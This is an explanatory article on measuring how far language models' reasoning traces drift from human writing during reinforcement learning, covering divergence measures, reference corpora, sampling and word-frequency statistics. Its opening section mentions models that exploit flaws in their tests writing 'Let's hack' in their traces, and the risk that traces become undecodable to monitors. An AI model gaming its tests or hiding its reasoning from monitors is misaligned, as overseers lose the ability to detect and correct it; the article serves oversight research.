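# Measuring how far a model's reasoning text has drifted from human writing

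## What drift in reasoning text is, and what can be measured of it

Many language models write out their reasoning, which can run to thousands of words, before they answer. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Developers teach models to reason like this largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and the training algorithm makes rewarded attempts more likely in future. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the final answer and not directly on the reasoning text. Much of the literature calls this "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR), because a program can usually check the answers. The base model is the model before this training, and checkpoints are copies saved during it.

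During such training, the traces can become less like anything a person would write. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives a mild example. The problem is to find how many sausages Dylan buys in all if he buys 38 chicken sausages and 6 more fish sausages than chicken sausages. One copy of Google's small Gemma model, trained to imitate worked solutions, began "Dylan bought 38 + 6 = 44 fish sausages" and added the 38 chicken sausages to get 82. Another copy, trained on answers alone, wrote "Chicken sausages are 38" twice in a row, repeated the clue about the fish, went on with "Total is 38 + 6 = 44", and then also reached 82. The repetition is unnecessary and the number of fish sausages is mislabelled as a total, but a reader can still follow the reasoning. The paper also reprints a passage that is much harder to follow, from an evaluation of OpenAI's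 GPT-5 by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. In that passage, fragments such as "Ear illusions." and "But forging above" lead up to "Now final code steps:".

People who oversee these models care about drift because they read the traces. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, describes monitors, which are automated systems that read a trace and flag signs of misbehaviour. Some traces do contain such signs. Models that exploit flaws in their tests have written "Let's hack" in theirs. Traces can also be informative because a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, can carry out a long enough chain of serial steps only by passing intermediate results through the text it writes. But the text can hold these results in a form that no reader can decode,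 and Korbak and colleagues worry that heavy outcome-based training may push traces that way. They suggest that if monitorability falls during training, a developer might prefer to return to an earlier checkpoint. To do that, the developer needs a number to compare across checkpoints.

A monitor needs more than legible wording, because a trace can read well and still have little to do with the answer that follows it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) built separate metrics for this problem in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

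### Why a reward on the answer leaves the wording free

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes one such training run in detail. The Chinese company started from a base model and trained it into a system named DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For each question the model sampled 16 outputs. A rule-based checker rewarded each output for a correct answer and, with equal weight, for placing the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. The algorithm then compared each output's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

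$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training made outputs with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Apart from the tags, $r_i$ does not depend on how the model words its trace. A trace in clear English and a trace in private shorthand get the same $A_i$ if both end in the right number, and every word in a successful trace, including filler, shares in the credit.

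One term did discourage drift by penalizing the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself. The penalty's coefficient was 0.001, and the developers replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps in a 10,400-step run. Such a penalty slows change between replacements but does little to keep the model near its starting point.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single trace. For the successor model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for models whose reasoning shifted from the language of the question into English. Rewards and decoding controls that favoured the target language reduced this shift but also lowered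 performance.

Sullivan and Koller prove that outcome-based training permits unlimited drift, but this is a worst-case result and does not mean that drift must occur. Pretraining on human text leaves models with a strong tendency to use words roughly as people do. Training can also affect the trace indirectly. Korbak and colleagues give the example of developers training a model's final outputs to please a rater, which may shift the trace too because the same weights produce both.

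Language drift was observed before reasoning models existed. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, found that agents pretrained on natural language could quickly diverge from it when their only reward was success at a task. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) classified the types of drift, using a game in which a speaker model describes one of two pictures and a listener model has to pick the right one.

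Structural drift is loss of fluency and grammar. A speaker tuned on the game's reward alone produced strings like "it is camping camping", and the average log probability of its messages under an ordinary language model fell to −442, against about −9 for a plain captioning model. With a penalty for diverging from the pretrained model, the figure was about −12. Semantic drift is a mismatch between words and what they refer to, as when a speaker used "tree" for the ground. Pragmatic drift occurs when a speaker and listener settle on a meaning beyond the literal one. Lazaridou and colleagues restricted one speaker to captions that people had written and let it adapt together with its listener. The listener then picked the correct picture 96% of the time, and human listeners 88%. One message, "Mike has a hat", was true of both pictures, but the listener model chose the right one because the pair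 had given the message a further meaning. Since people wrote all the captions, comparing their wording with human writing would reveal almost no drift.

### Distributions and divergences

A comparison of wording can measure a change in distribution. A distribution over texts gives every possible text a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. A language model defines such a distribution explicitly. It assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text. Human writers define a distribution too, at least in principle, because a person facing a given problem has some probability of writing any particular text.

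Take one small feature of a trace, its opening word. Suppose that people open with "First" half the time and with "Let" the other half, so P = (0.5, 0.5), and that a model opens with "First" in nine traces out of ten, so Q = (0.9, 0.1). The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how badly one distribution stands in for another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

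It is zero when the two are identical and otherwise positive, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It also depends on the order:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.1}\approx 0.51$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.37$$

KL(P||Q) averages over what people write, and it grows without limit as the model becomes less likely to write something people often write. If the model opened with "Let" only once in a thousand traces, KL(P||Q) would be about 2.76, and if it never did, KL(P||Q) would be infinite. KL(Q||P) averages over what the model writes, and it becomes large only when the model often uses openings that people hardly ever use. Dropping "Let" altogether would bring it only to 0.69.

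Both directions of the divergence have been used to limit drift. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) splits the divergence from model to reference into two parts, either of which is easy to mistake for the whole. One is the average log probability that the reference gives to the model's text, and the other is the entropy, or spread, of the model's own output. Both must be high for the divergence to be low. A model that kept repeating one very ordinary sentence would do well on the first part but still be far from the reference, because its entropy would be low.

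The Jensen-Shannon divergence removes the asymmetry. It compares each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

In the example M = (0.7, 0.3), the two terms are about 0.087 and 0.116 before halving, and the result is about 0.10 nats. Each word's probability in M is at least half its probability in P or Q, so no ratio inside the logarithm exceeds 2 and the total is at most ln 2, about 0.69. This makes the measure safe to use on word counts with many zeros. However, it saturates at 0.69 once two bodies of text have no words in common, so it can't register any further drift.

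### The formal definition, and why nobody can compute it

Sullivan and Koller define the language drift of a model π as an expected KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P^{\mathrm{HL}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here x is a prompt drawn from the human distribution of prompts, and P^HL(· | x) is the human distribution over pairs of a trace and an answer for that prompt. We take the divergence from human to model for each prompt, then average over prompts because the model does not choose what people ask it.

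The definition gives a distance from human writing at one moment, whereas "drift" usually means movement over training. A base model's text already differs somewhat from human writing, and a later checkpoint's text could move far from the base model's without ending up any further from human writing.

The direction of the divergence also matters. Suppose that, for every prompt, a model writes exactly as a person would half the time and otherwise writes gibberish that people almost never produce. The human-to-model divergence is only ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, because the model still gives every human text half the probability that a person would. The model-to-human divergence grows without bound as the gibberish becomes less likely to come from a person. So the formal definition can give a large divergence when a model loses human ways of writing but adds little when it invents new ones, even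 though the new ones are what readers notice and complain about.

Nobody has P^HL, which Sullivan and Koller treat as an unknown fixed point. It is also unclear whose writing it should describe. They allow for a version specific to a task such as mathematics, and they point out that bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese counts as drift. Even with a stand-in for the human distribution, the exact sum would be infeasible to compute because it runs over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{1280}$ possible traces of 256 tokens.

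Measured as KL divergence, drift equals cross-entropy (the average negative log probability that the model gives to human text) minus the entropy of the human text. That entropy is unknown, but it is the same for every checkpoint, so subtracting one checkpoint's drift from another's cancels it. Scoring a good sample of human reasoning on the same prompts under both checkpoints would therefore estimate the change in drift, even though neither checkpoint's drift is known. Such a sample is hard to get because people seldom write down their thinking in full.

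### Four substitutes, and two kinds of number

In practice, researchers replace the human distribution with something available, usually a reference corpus of human-written text. They make the comparison in four main ways.

- **Frequencies:** count how often each word or short phrase occurs in the traces and in the reference corpus, and compare the two sets of proportions.
- **Novelty:** count how much of the traces consists of words or phrases that the reference corpus does not contain.
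- **Embeddings:** turn each text into a vector with a language model and compare the two clouds of vectors, as the score MAUVE does after grouping the vectors into clusters.
- **Model probabilities:** let another language model, most often the base model, supply the probabilities that nobody has for human writing.

Used on whole bodies of text, these give corpus-level measures, which exist only as comparisons between one collection and another. A per-trace score needs only a single trace. In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from the autumn 2025 cohort of the research programme SPAR, a language model judge rated each response from 0 to 100 on things like grammar, word choice and ease of understanding. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) also uses a capable model, with a fixed prompt, to score legibility and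 coverage (roughly, how much of the necessary reasoning the trace contains). DeepSeek's share of words in the target language is another per-trace score, and it takes very little compute. Some quantities can be used at either level. The log probability of one trace under the base model is a per-trace score, while estimating the divergence between two models requires many traces.

An average of per-trace scores, even over ten thousand traces, is not a corpus-level measure, because each trace is scored without regard to the others. In the earlier example of opening words, when the share of traces that begin with "First" rises from half to nine in ten, the Jensen-Shannon divergence rises from 0 to 0.10. The average rating stays the same, because a trace that begins with "First" is ordinary and a judge has no reason to mark it down.

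Real training runs contain changes of this sort. The SPAR project trained small models at high sampling temperatures, which it called somewhat unrealistic, and got correct answers with stray tokens scattered through the reasoning. A reader can see from one trace that "Schedulers" is out of place in a sum about babysitting money, but has to count over many traces to find that the same token turned up in separate runs with different random seeds. During the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the word "wait" suddenly became more common in passages where the model went back over its work. That change is even harder to detect from a single trace, because people also write "wait" when checking their own work.

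## Choosing the human reference and sampling the traces

The choice of human reference determines whether a rise in the word "wait" counts as drift away from human writing. Textbook solutions hardly ever use the word as an interjection, while a person talking through a hard problem may use it constantly. Linguists use the term register for a variety of language tied to a purpose, such as textbook prose, private notes or conversation. A reference corpus in the wrong register can make an ordinary trace look as if it had drifted.

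### Four candidate references

For mathematical traces, the obvious candidates for a human reference are worked solutions, such as those in GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). Like traces, they work through mathematics step by step, and a developer can rule out differences of topic by giving the model the same problems. But people usually write up a solution after they have found the answer, so worked solutions leave out false starts and are far shorter than a trace of several thousand words. A trace that includes "no, that's wrong, try 12 instead" differs from them even before the training being studied has changed anything. Many models have also been trained on these solutions already. If the starting checkpoint imitates them closely, its distance from them will be artificially small, and almost any later change will look like drift from human writing.

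Forum answers, such as those on mathematics or programming Q&A sites, are looser and cover many more subjects. They contain first-person remarks, hedges and snippets of code. However, they explain something to another person, usually after the writer has worked it out. The questions may be a better match, because people who ask for help often show a failed attempt.

General web text is useful for finding novel vocabulary because there is so much of it. A word that never occurs in billions of words of web text is unusual. Web text is a poor choice for measuring overall distance, because most of it isn't reasoning and the result would mainly reflect differences in topic and genre.

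The closest human counterpart to a trace is a transcript of someone thinking aloud while solving a problem. Psychologists have long collected these transcripts, but coding them by hand kept samples small. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, automated the transcription and coding. They recorded 640 people playing the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, and kept 4,947 usable trials. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, collected 1,346 human transcripts on 30 problems that need no special expertise, and sampled one trace per problem from each of 15 models. This comes close to meeting the formal definition of drift, which requires human and model reasoning on identical prompts, although 30 prompts is very few. Li and colleagues compared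 how often people and models used reasoning moves such as checking and backtracking, but the same design would work for comparing their wording.

Think-aloud transcripts keep the false starts, but they are speech. They have the loose syntax of talk and no written formulas, and transcription software adds errors, such as turning silence into "Thank you." They are also short, since at an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, one of Wurgaft and colleagues' three-minute trials yields at most 450 words. People also leave some thoughts unspoken, and having to speak may affect how they work. Participants who thought aloud took an average of 125 seconds per problem, compared with 118 for a control group. They solved 49% of the problems, compared with 53% for the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Thinking aloud showed no sign of changing which problems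 people found hard.

In studies of ordinary text, the choice of register affects both how far models are from human writing and which model comes closest. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) compared human texts with the output of seven models in five registers. It counted 67 linguistic features in each text, such as past-tense verbs and nominalizations (nouns like "development"), and computed a distance between the human and model counts. Every model was further from the human texts than two human samples were from each other. Qwen models came closest to people in conversation, fiction and news, while Apertus 70B came closest in academic introductions and how-to articles. The distances were generally much larger for conversation than for how-to articles. A think-aloud reference would therefore probably put any model far from people at the outset,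 whatever its training.

No single reference matches a trace well, so it makes sense to use two from different registers, such as worked solutions and think-aloud transcripts. If a checkpoint moves away from both, a mismatch with one of them is unlikely to explain the drift.

### Model-written text in the reference

A reference corpus from the recent web will contain some model-written text. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that the launch of ChatGPT coincided with a sharp drop in how much online texts varied in linguistic complexity. The timing doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused the drop, but it suggests treating web text from before and after the launch as separate corpora.

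Text published under a person's name can still show a model's influence, so a human byline is not enough to qualify it for the human reference. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays that people wrote with a model's help had about half as many pronouns as essays that people wrote alone. Even when models made only minimal edits to a person's text, they cut pronouns by 31–56% and increased adjectives by 40–87%. People revising text typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

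In the simplest case, the effect on a measurement is easy to work out. Let P be the distribution of human text and Q the distribution of the model's traces, and suppose that a share c of the reference R has the same distribution as the traces:

$$R=(1-c)P+cQ \quad\Rightarrow\quad R-Q=(1-c)(P-Q)$$

If a fraction c of the reference comes from the model, every difference in frequency between the reference and the traces is multiplied by 1 − c. In the earlier example, people open with "First" 50% of the time and the model does so 90% of the time. If a quarter of the reference comes from the model, the reference opens with "First" 60% of the time, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence falls from 0.10 to 0.06 nats. Real contamination would bias the result less predictably, because ordinary chatbot prose does not read much like a reasoning trace. Updating the reference corpus between two measurements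 is worse, because the reference then changes along with the traces.

The remedy for contamination by model-written text is a fixed corpus that ends before a set date. Nieth and colleagues used only texts from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, point out that recent base models may also have trained on other models' output. They liken the older davinci-002 to "pre-nuclear steel", metal made before atomic tests spread radioactive fallout. A dated corpus lacks words that people have adopted since, so names of recent software will count as novel unless the prompts avoid them. The think-aloud transcripts are recent but less likely to be contaminated, because a participant would have to read a chatbot's text aloud while being recorded.

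### Reporting change instead of distance

Even with a clean reference, register and earlier training leave a gap unrelated to the training under study. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, had models continue human texts from a range of genres. The base versions of Meta's Llama 3 used grammatical features at close to human rates. The instruction-tuned models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3, had been further trained to follow requests. They used present participial clauses (such as GPT-4o's "leaning on his agility") at 2 to 5 times the human rate. If outcome-based training starts from an instruction-tuned model, the model's traces may already show such habits.

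A developer can remove most of this gap by measuring every checkpoint against the same reference and reporting the change since the start:

$$\Delta_t = D(Q_t, R) - D(Q_0, R)$$

Here D is the chosen measure, R the reference corpus, Q₀ the traces from the first checkpoint and Q_t those from a later one. The initial gap appears in both terms but does not cancel exactly. If the first checkpoint's traces are already close to the Jensen-Shannon ceiling of 0.69 nats, they have little room to move further away, so the same drift will produce a smaller Δ. This is a reason to prefer a reference reasonably close to the traces, even when only the change matters.

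Reporting the change also has a more serious weakness, which is that the text can move a long way while its distance from the reference stays the same. Suppose that every trace opens with one of three words, in these proportions:

| | "First" | "Let" | "Okay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| First checkpoint | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Later checkpoint | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Both checkpoints have a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.107 nats from the human reference, so Δ is zero. But they are 0.146 nats from each other, because the model lost one pattern that is unusual in human writing and gained another.

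The square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence obeys the triangle inequality, so there is a limit to what Δ can reveal:

$$\left|\sqrt{D(Q_t,R)}-\sqrt{D(Q_0,R)}\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{D(Q_0,Q_t)}$$

If the distance from the reference changes, the text must have moved by at least the amount on the left. If the distance does not change, the text may have stayed put or moved a long way. The solution is to measure the distance between the two checkpoints' traces as well. (The base model can also serve as a reference through the probabilities it assigns to text.)

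Breaking the result down by feature helps for the same reason. Milička and colleagues report the size and sign of a model's shift on each of six dimensions of style, such as narrative against non-narrative. Two checkpoints that had moved equally far in opposite directions would then look different.

### Drawing comparable samples

Every checkpoint should answer the same prompts in the same template, and the prompts should not appear in the training data. Changing only the wording of a prompt can change the result. When Nieth and colleagues varied the order, tone and formality of their conversation prompts, the measured distances changed, although the ranking of the models did not.

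The sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, also has to stay fixed. At a temperature of 1, with no restriction on which tokens the model may choose, the text follows the model's own distribution. Nieth and colleagues used this setting. Lower temperatures favor likely tokens and can hide drift in the rarer ones. At temperature 0, some models that Milička and colleagues tested in Czech repeated one sentence or paragraph indefinitely.

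Sample sizes must match because two samples from the same source are never identical. If each sample contains N words drawn independently from the same distribution over k distinct words, and N is large enough for most of those words to turn up several times, the expected Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is roughly

$$\frac{k-1}{4N}\ \text{nats}$$

With 1,000 distinct words, that comes to 0.0025 nats for samples of 100,000 words and 0.025 for samples of 10,000. Comparing a large sample from the first checkpoint with a small one from the last would therefore show drift even if the model had not changed. The true figure will normally be higher, because words in a real trace are not independent: a trace tends to repeat the words related to its topic. Nieth and colleagues also found, using their own measure, that the distance between two human samples dropped steeply as the sample size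 rose from 50 to 400 texts and then levelled off. They chose a sample size of 600.

Samples need to match in length as well as number when traces grow longer during training, as often happens in outcome-based reinforcement learning. Some measures, including MAUVE, are themselves sensitive to length. Nieth and colleagues cut every text to about 400 tokens, but doing this to reasoning traces could remove the text that matters. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) found that the beginnings of traces were usually clear and that later parts were much more likely to be illegible. It is safer to take windows of equal length from the beginning, middle and end of each trace, and to compare windows from the same position.

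Even when the prompts are fixed and the model writes about each subject as before, overall word frequencies can shift because traces on some subjects become longer. Suppose half the prompts are about mathematics and half about chemistry, and the traces are equally long at first. If only the mathematics traces double in length, mathematics will supply two thirds of the words. Computing frequencies separately for each task and then averaging them with fixed weights avoids this problem. The sample should also include traces with wrong answers. As a model improves, it solves harder problems, so a sample of only correct traces will gradually shift toward longer and more difficult reasoning.

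Code, formulas and text quoted from the prompt need a written rule, applied in the same way to the traces and the reference. One workable rule is to replace each code block and formula with a placeholder, remove any run of eight or more words copied from the prompt, and record how much text each step removes. These amounts are worth tracking because they can reveal changes in behaviour, such as a model starting to quote the question three times per trace. A model's private shorthand can look like code to a simple filter, which could then remove evidence of the drift, so someone should read a sample of what the filter removes.

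Stock phrases also need checking because they can inflate word rates. Reinhart and colleagues found that some Llama models used "continuation" at up to 52 times the human rate, partly because their outputs sometimes began with "Here is the continuation of the text…".

### Faulty inference that looks like drift

All of this assumes that the text comes from the model as its developers trained it. Other companies often host open models, and a badly configured server can produce nonsense that resembles severe drift.

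A dispute over DeepSeek-R1 shows how easily this can happen. Jose tested 14 models on graduate-level science questions and had GPT-4o score the traces for illegibility, where 1 meant clear prose and 8 meant near gibberish. Jose reported that R1, R1-Zero and the reasoning model QwQ often mixed random words and nonsensical phrases into their reasoning. One R1 trace included "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts". DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built from, almost never did this, so Jose thought reinforcement learning was the likely cause.

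The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2026), in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, reran the R1 experiment with Jose's code and changed only the company hosting the model:

| | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partially correct. No trace from the new host scored above 5, while Jose had reported that 29.4% scored above 7. On the questions with the least legible original traces, the share of incorrect answers fell from 78% to 48%. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both hosts ran the model at the same reduced numerical precision, so precision does not explain the difference.

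The accuracy figures are the best evidence about which host was at fault. A misconfigured server could plausibly make a model both less legible and less accurate, but it would be odd for a fault to improve both. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so nobody can check the two hosts against the developer's version. The rerun convinced Jose that faulty set-ups had contaminated the R1 results. He thought the QwQ results were probably less sensitive to the choice of host, but wasn't confident. The rerun doesn't cast doubt on DeepSeek's report that R1-Zero mixed languages, because that came from the developer and concerned a different model.

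A coherent final answer doesn't rule out a broken server. According to nostalgebraist, server faults can affect the final response as well as the reasoning, but in Jose's experiment the final responses were coherent even after illegible reasoning.

Anyone who has the model's weights and a trusted copy of the software can run a better check. At temperature 1, a working server draws each token from the model's distribution, so the average negative log probability that the trusted copy gives to the sampled tokens should match the average entropy it computes at the same positions. Random words would push the first average well above the second. Even without this check, a developer should run every checkpoint on the same software at the same precision, and sample the first checkpoint again alongside the last. If the new sample from the first checkpoint differs from the old one, something other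 than training has changed.

### How much difference to expect by chance

Even when the samples are comparable, a measured change has to be compared with the baseline spread, which is how much the measure varies between samples that should not differ. There are several ways to estimate this spread.

Nieth and colleagues repeatedly drew two non-overlapping groups of 600 texts from the human corpus and computed the distance between them. In every register, 95% of these distances fell within a range whose upper end was about 0.0025. A model with a distance above that was further from human writing than one group of human texts would normally be from another.

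The split has to be random. Milička and colleagues compared the first part of each human text with the second part, and found that the second parts were noticeably less conversational and more informational. This was the right baseline for them, because their models had to continue a text from its midpoint. But it would overestimate chance variation, because texts change as they go on. The split should also keep each text or trace whole. In Reinhart and colleagues' data, one Llama model appeared to use the name "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because a single document repeated it 308 times. If that document were divided between the halves, they would look much more alike than two independent samples would.

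The same method works for the first checkpoint. A developer can sample two traces for each prompt, put one in each half at random, and repeat the split a thousand times. The distances between the halves show how much two samples from an unchanged model differ, and the developer should compare them with the distance between the first checkpoint and a later one. For Δ, the developer should instead measure each half's distance from the reference and subtract one from the other. If 95% of those differences lie between −0.004 and 0.004, a Δ of 0.003 is no evidence of drift.

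Two training runs with the same data and settings but different random seeds will produce somewhat different models, and their traces may differ by more than sampling alone would explain. Splitting one checkpoint's traces doesn't measure this. The variation matters most when a developer wants to know whether a change to the training, such as a new reward, caused more drift. With one run of each kind, the developer can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the seed. Repeating a large run is expensive, so the estimate of seed variation may have to come from two or three runs of a smaller model. Repeated runs can also show whether drift has a consistent direction. The same stray token turned up in the SPAR project's runs with different seeds, so chance in a single run was no longer a good explanation for it.

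## Comparing word and phrase frequencies

The simplest way to compare two samples of traces, or a sample of traces with a reference corpus, is to count how often each word appears in each. Counting takes little computing power, and anyone can check a surprising result with a text search.

### From text to rates

A comparison of word frequencies takes five steps:

1. Normalise the text, for example so that "Wait", "wait" and "wait," count as one word.
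2. Count each word in each sample.
3. Divide each count by the length of the sample and multiply by a million, to get a rate per million words.
4. If the measure uses a ratio, smooth the counts by adding a small amount to each, so that a word missing from one sample doesn't make the ratio infinite.
5. Compare the two sets of rates.

Normalisation needs the most care because it can erase drift. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou et al., 2026) tracked the word "wait" through the training of several open models, including OLMo-3, whose developers released checkpoints from each stage. During reinforcement learning, the share of OLMo-3's uses of "wait" that were followed by a comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5%, as the model began to favour forms like "Wait no" and "Wait let me". A count that strips punctuation would miss this change, so it is worth counting twice, with and without punctuation and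 capitals. Misspellings should stay as they are, since they may be part of the drift.

Words are a better unit than tokens. A model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may treat "Wait" and "wait" as different tokens and break a rare word into several pieces. Kou and colleagues joined the tokens back into text before searching for every variant of "wait", although they report rates per 1,000 tokens.

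### One total and a ranked list

The Jensen-Shannon divergence gives a single total, to which each word w adds a share that depends on its proportions P(w) and Q(w) in the two samples and their average M(w):

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_w\left[P(w)\ln\frac{P(w)}{M(w)}+Q(w)\ln\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}\right]$$

Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann (2015), in *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails*, explain that the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two samples equals the average information that one randomly drawn word gives about which sample it came from. At the maximum of ln 2, any single word is enough to identify its sample. If a model replaced the words that make up 1% of its text with words not found in the original, the divergence between the two versions would be 1% of the maximum, or about 0.007 nats.

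The total does not show which words are responsible. For that, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*, recommend a log-odds ratio with a Dirichlet prior. The prior works like a number of imaginary words added to each sample before the comparison. Suppose word w occurs $y_w$ times among the n words of the later sample and $y'_w$ times among the n′ words of the earlier one. The prior adds $\alpha_w$ occurrences of w to each sample, and $\alpha_0$ words in all:

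$$\delta_w=\ln\frac{y_w+\alpha_w}{n+\alpha_0-y_w-\alpha_w}-\ln\frac{y'_w+\alpha_w}{n'+\alpha_0-y'_w-\alpha_w}$$

Each fraction is the odds of the word, meaning its occurrences divided by those of all other words. A positive $\delta_w$ means that the word has become more common. Dividing by an approximate standard deviation gives a z-score, which allows for chance variation:

$$z_w=\frac{\delta_w}{\sigma_w},\qquad \sigma_w^2\approx\frac{1}{y_w+\alpha_w}+\frac{1}{y'_w+\alpha_w}$$

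In the version that Monroe and colleagues call informative, the imaginary words are in the same proportions as the words in a larger body of text, so "the" gets far more of them than "nuclear". This pulls the estimates towards no difference, most strongly when the samples are small.

The table below applies both formulas to invented samples of 100,000 words from two checkpoints. The prior adds 10,000 words in the same proportions as the two samples combined.

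| Word | First checkpoint, per million | Later checkpoint, per million | Share of JS total | δ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 50,000 | 46,000 | 5% | −0.08 | −4.1 |
| so | 10,000 | 13,000 | 12% | 0.24 | 6.0 |
| therefore | 3,000 | 1,500 | 16% | −0.63 | −6.6 |
| wait | 1,000 | 4,000 | 61% | 1.23 | 12.1 |
| watchers | 0 | 120 | 5% | 3.04 | 2.3 |
| all other words | 936,000 | 935,380 | under 1% | | |

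For "wait", the proportions are 0.001 and 0.004 and their average is 0.0025, so the word adds

$$\tfrac12\left[0.001\ln\tfrac{0.001}{0.0025}+0.004\ln\tfrac{0.004}{0.0025}\right]\approx 0.00048$$

to a total of 0.00079 nats. For the log-odds ratio, the counts are 100 and 400 and the prior adds 25 to each:

$$\delta=\ln\tfrac{425}{109{,}575}-\ln\tfrac{125}{109{,}875}\approx 1.23,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\tfrac1{425}+\tfrac1{125}}\approx 0.10$$

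Which word changed most depends on how the words are ranked. It is "the" by raw change in rate, "watchers" by δ, and "wait" by z-score. Monroe and colleagues found the same pattern in US senators' speeches about abortion. Ranking by the difference in proportions put "to" at the top of the Democratic list and "the" at the top of the Republican one, because the rates of common words vary most in absolute terms. Ranking by ratios favoured obscure words. The odds of a Republican using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, but for "April" they were 7.4 times. The z-scores gave high ranks to words that matter to the debate, such as "women" and "baby", and the informative prior then removed most of the remaining function words from the Republican list.

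The z-score treats every occurrence of a word as an independent draw, yet all 12 uses of "watchers" in the example could come from one trace. Reporting how many traces contain each word helps, as does estimating the uncertainty by resampling whole problems, which Kou and colleagues did for some of their measures. The score also depends heavily on the prior when one of the counts is zero. If the prior added 1,000 words instead of 10,000, the z-score of "watchers" would fall from 2.3 to 1.3. Words that are absent from one of the two sets of text therefore need separate treatment.

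A ranked list can also fill up with words specific to the prompts' subject. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) deals with this by computing z-scores separately on two benchmarks and ranking each word by the lower of its two scores. A developer could do the same with mathematics and programming traces, so that a word ranks high only if it has become more common in both.

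### Why small samples look too far apart

The earlier estimate of the chance divergence between two samples of N words, (k − 1)/4N nats, holds only if most of the k distinct words appear several times. In real text they don't, because a few words are extremely common and a vast number are rare. Longer samples therefore keep adding new words, and many rare words appear in only one of the two samples by chance.

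Gerlach and colleagues worked out how much this matters. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the frequency of the r-th most common word is roughly proportional to $r^{-\gamma}$, with γ above 1. The number of distinct words in a sample then grows as $N^{1/\gamma}$, and the upward bias in the divergence shrinks only as

$$N^{1/\gamma-1}$$

instead of as 1/N. With γ = 1.77, which they used for English, halving the bias takes about five times as much text.

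In their simulations, two samples of about 100,000 words from the same English word distribution had a divergence of roughly a tenth of the maximum, or 0.07 nats. For a distribution without a heavy tail, the figure was about a hundred times smaller. The drift in the invented table is only 0.00079 nats, so in a calculation over the full vocabulary it would be too small to distinguish from the bias. The table avoids this problem because it puts nearly all the rare words into one row. The same approach works on real traces if one counts each word on a fixed list, such as the 1,000 most common words in the reference corpus, and groups everything else into a single category. However, this method misses changes among the rare words.

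Another remedy is to use a divergence that gives rare words less weight. Gerlach and colleagues suggest a variant "of order 2", which simplifies to

$$D_2(P,Q)=\frac14\sum_w\big(P(w)-Q(w)\big)^2$$

The bias of $D_2$ shrinks as 1/N even when the distribution has a heavy tail. But common words dominate $D_2$, so it is a poor way to find unusual vocabulary. In the invented table, "the" accounts for 44% of $D_2$ and "watchers" for 0.04%.

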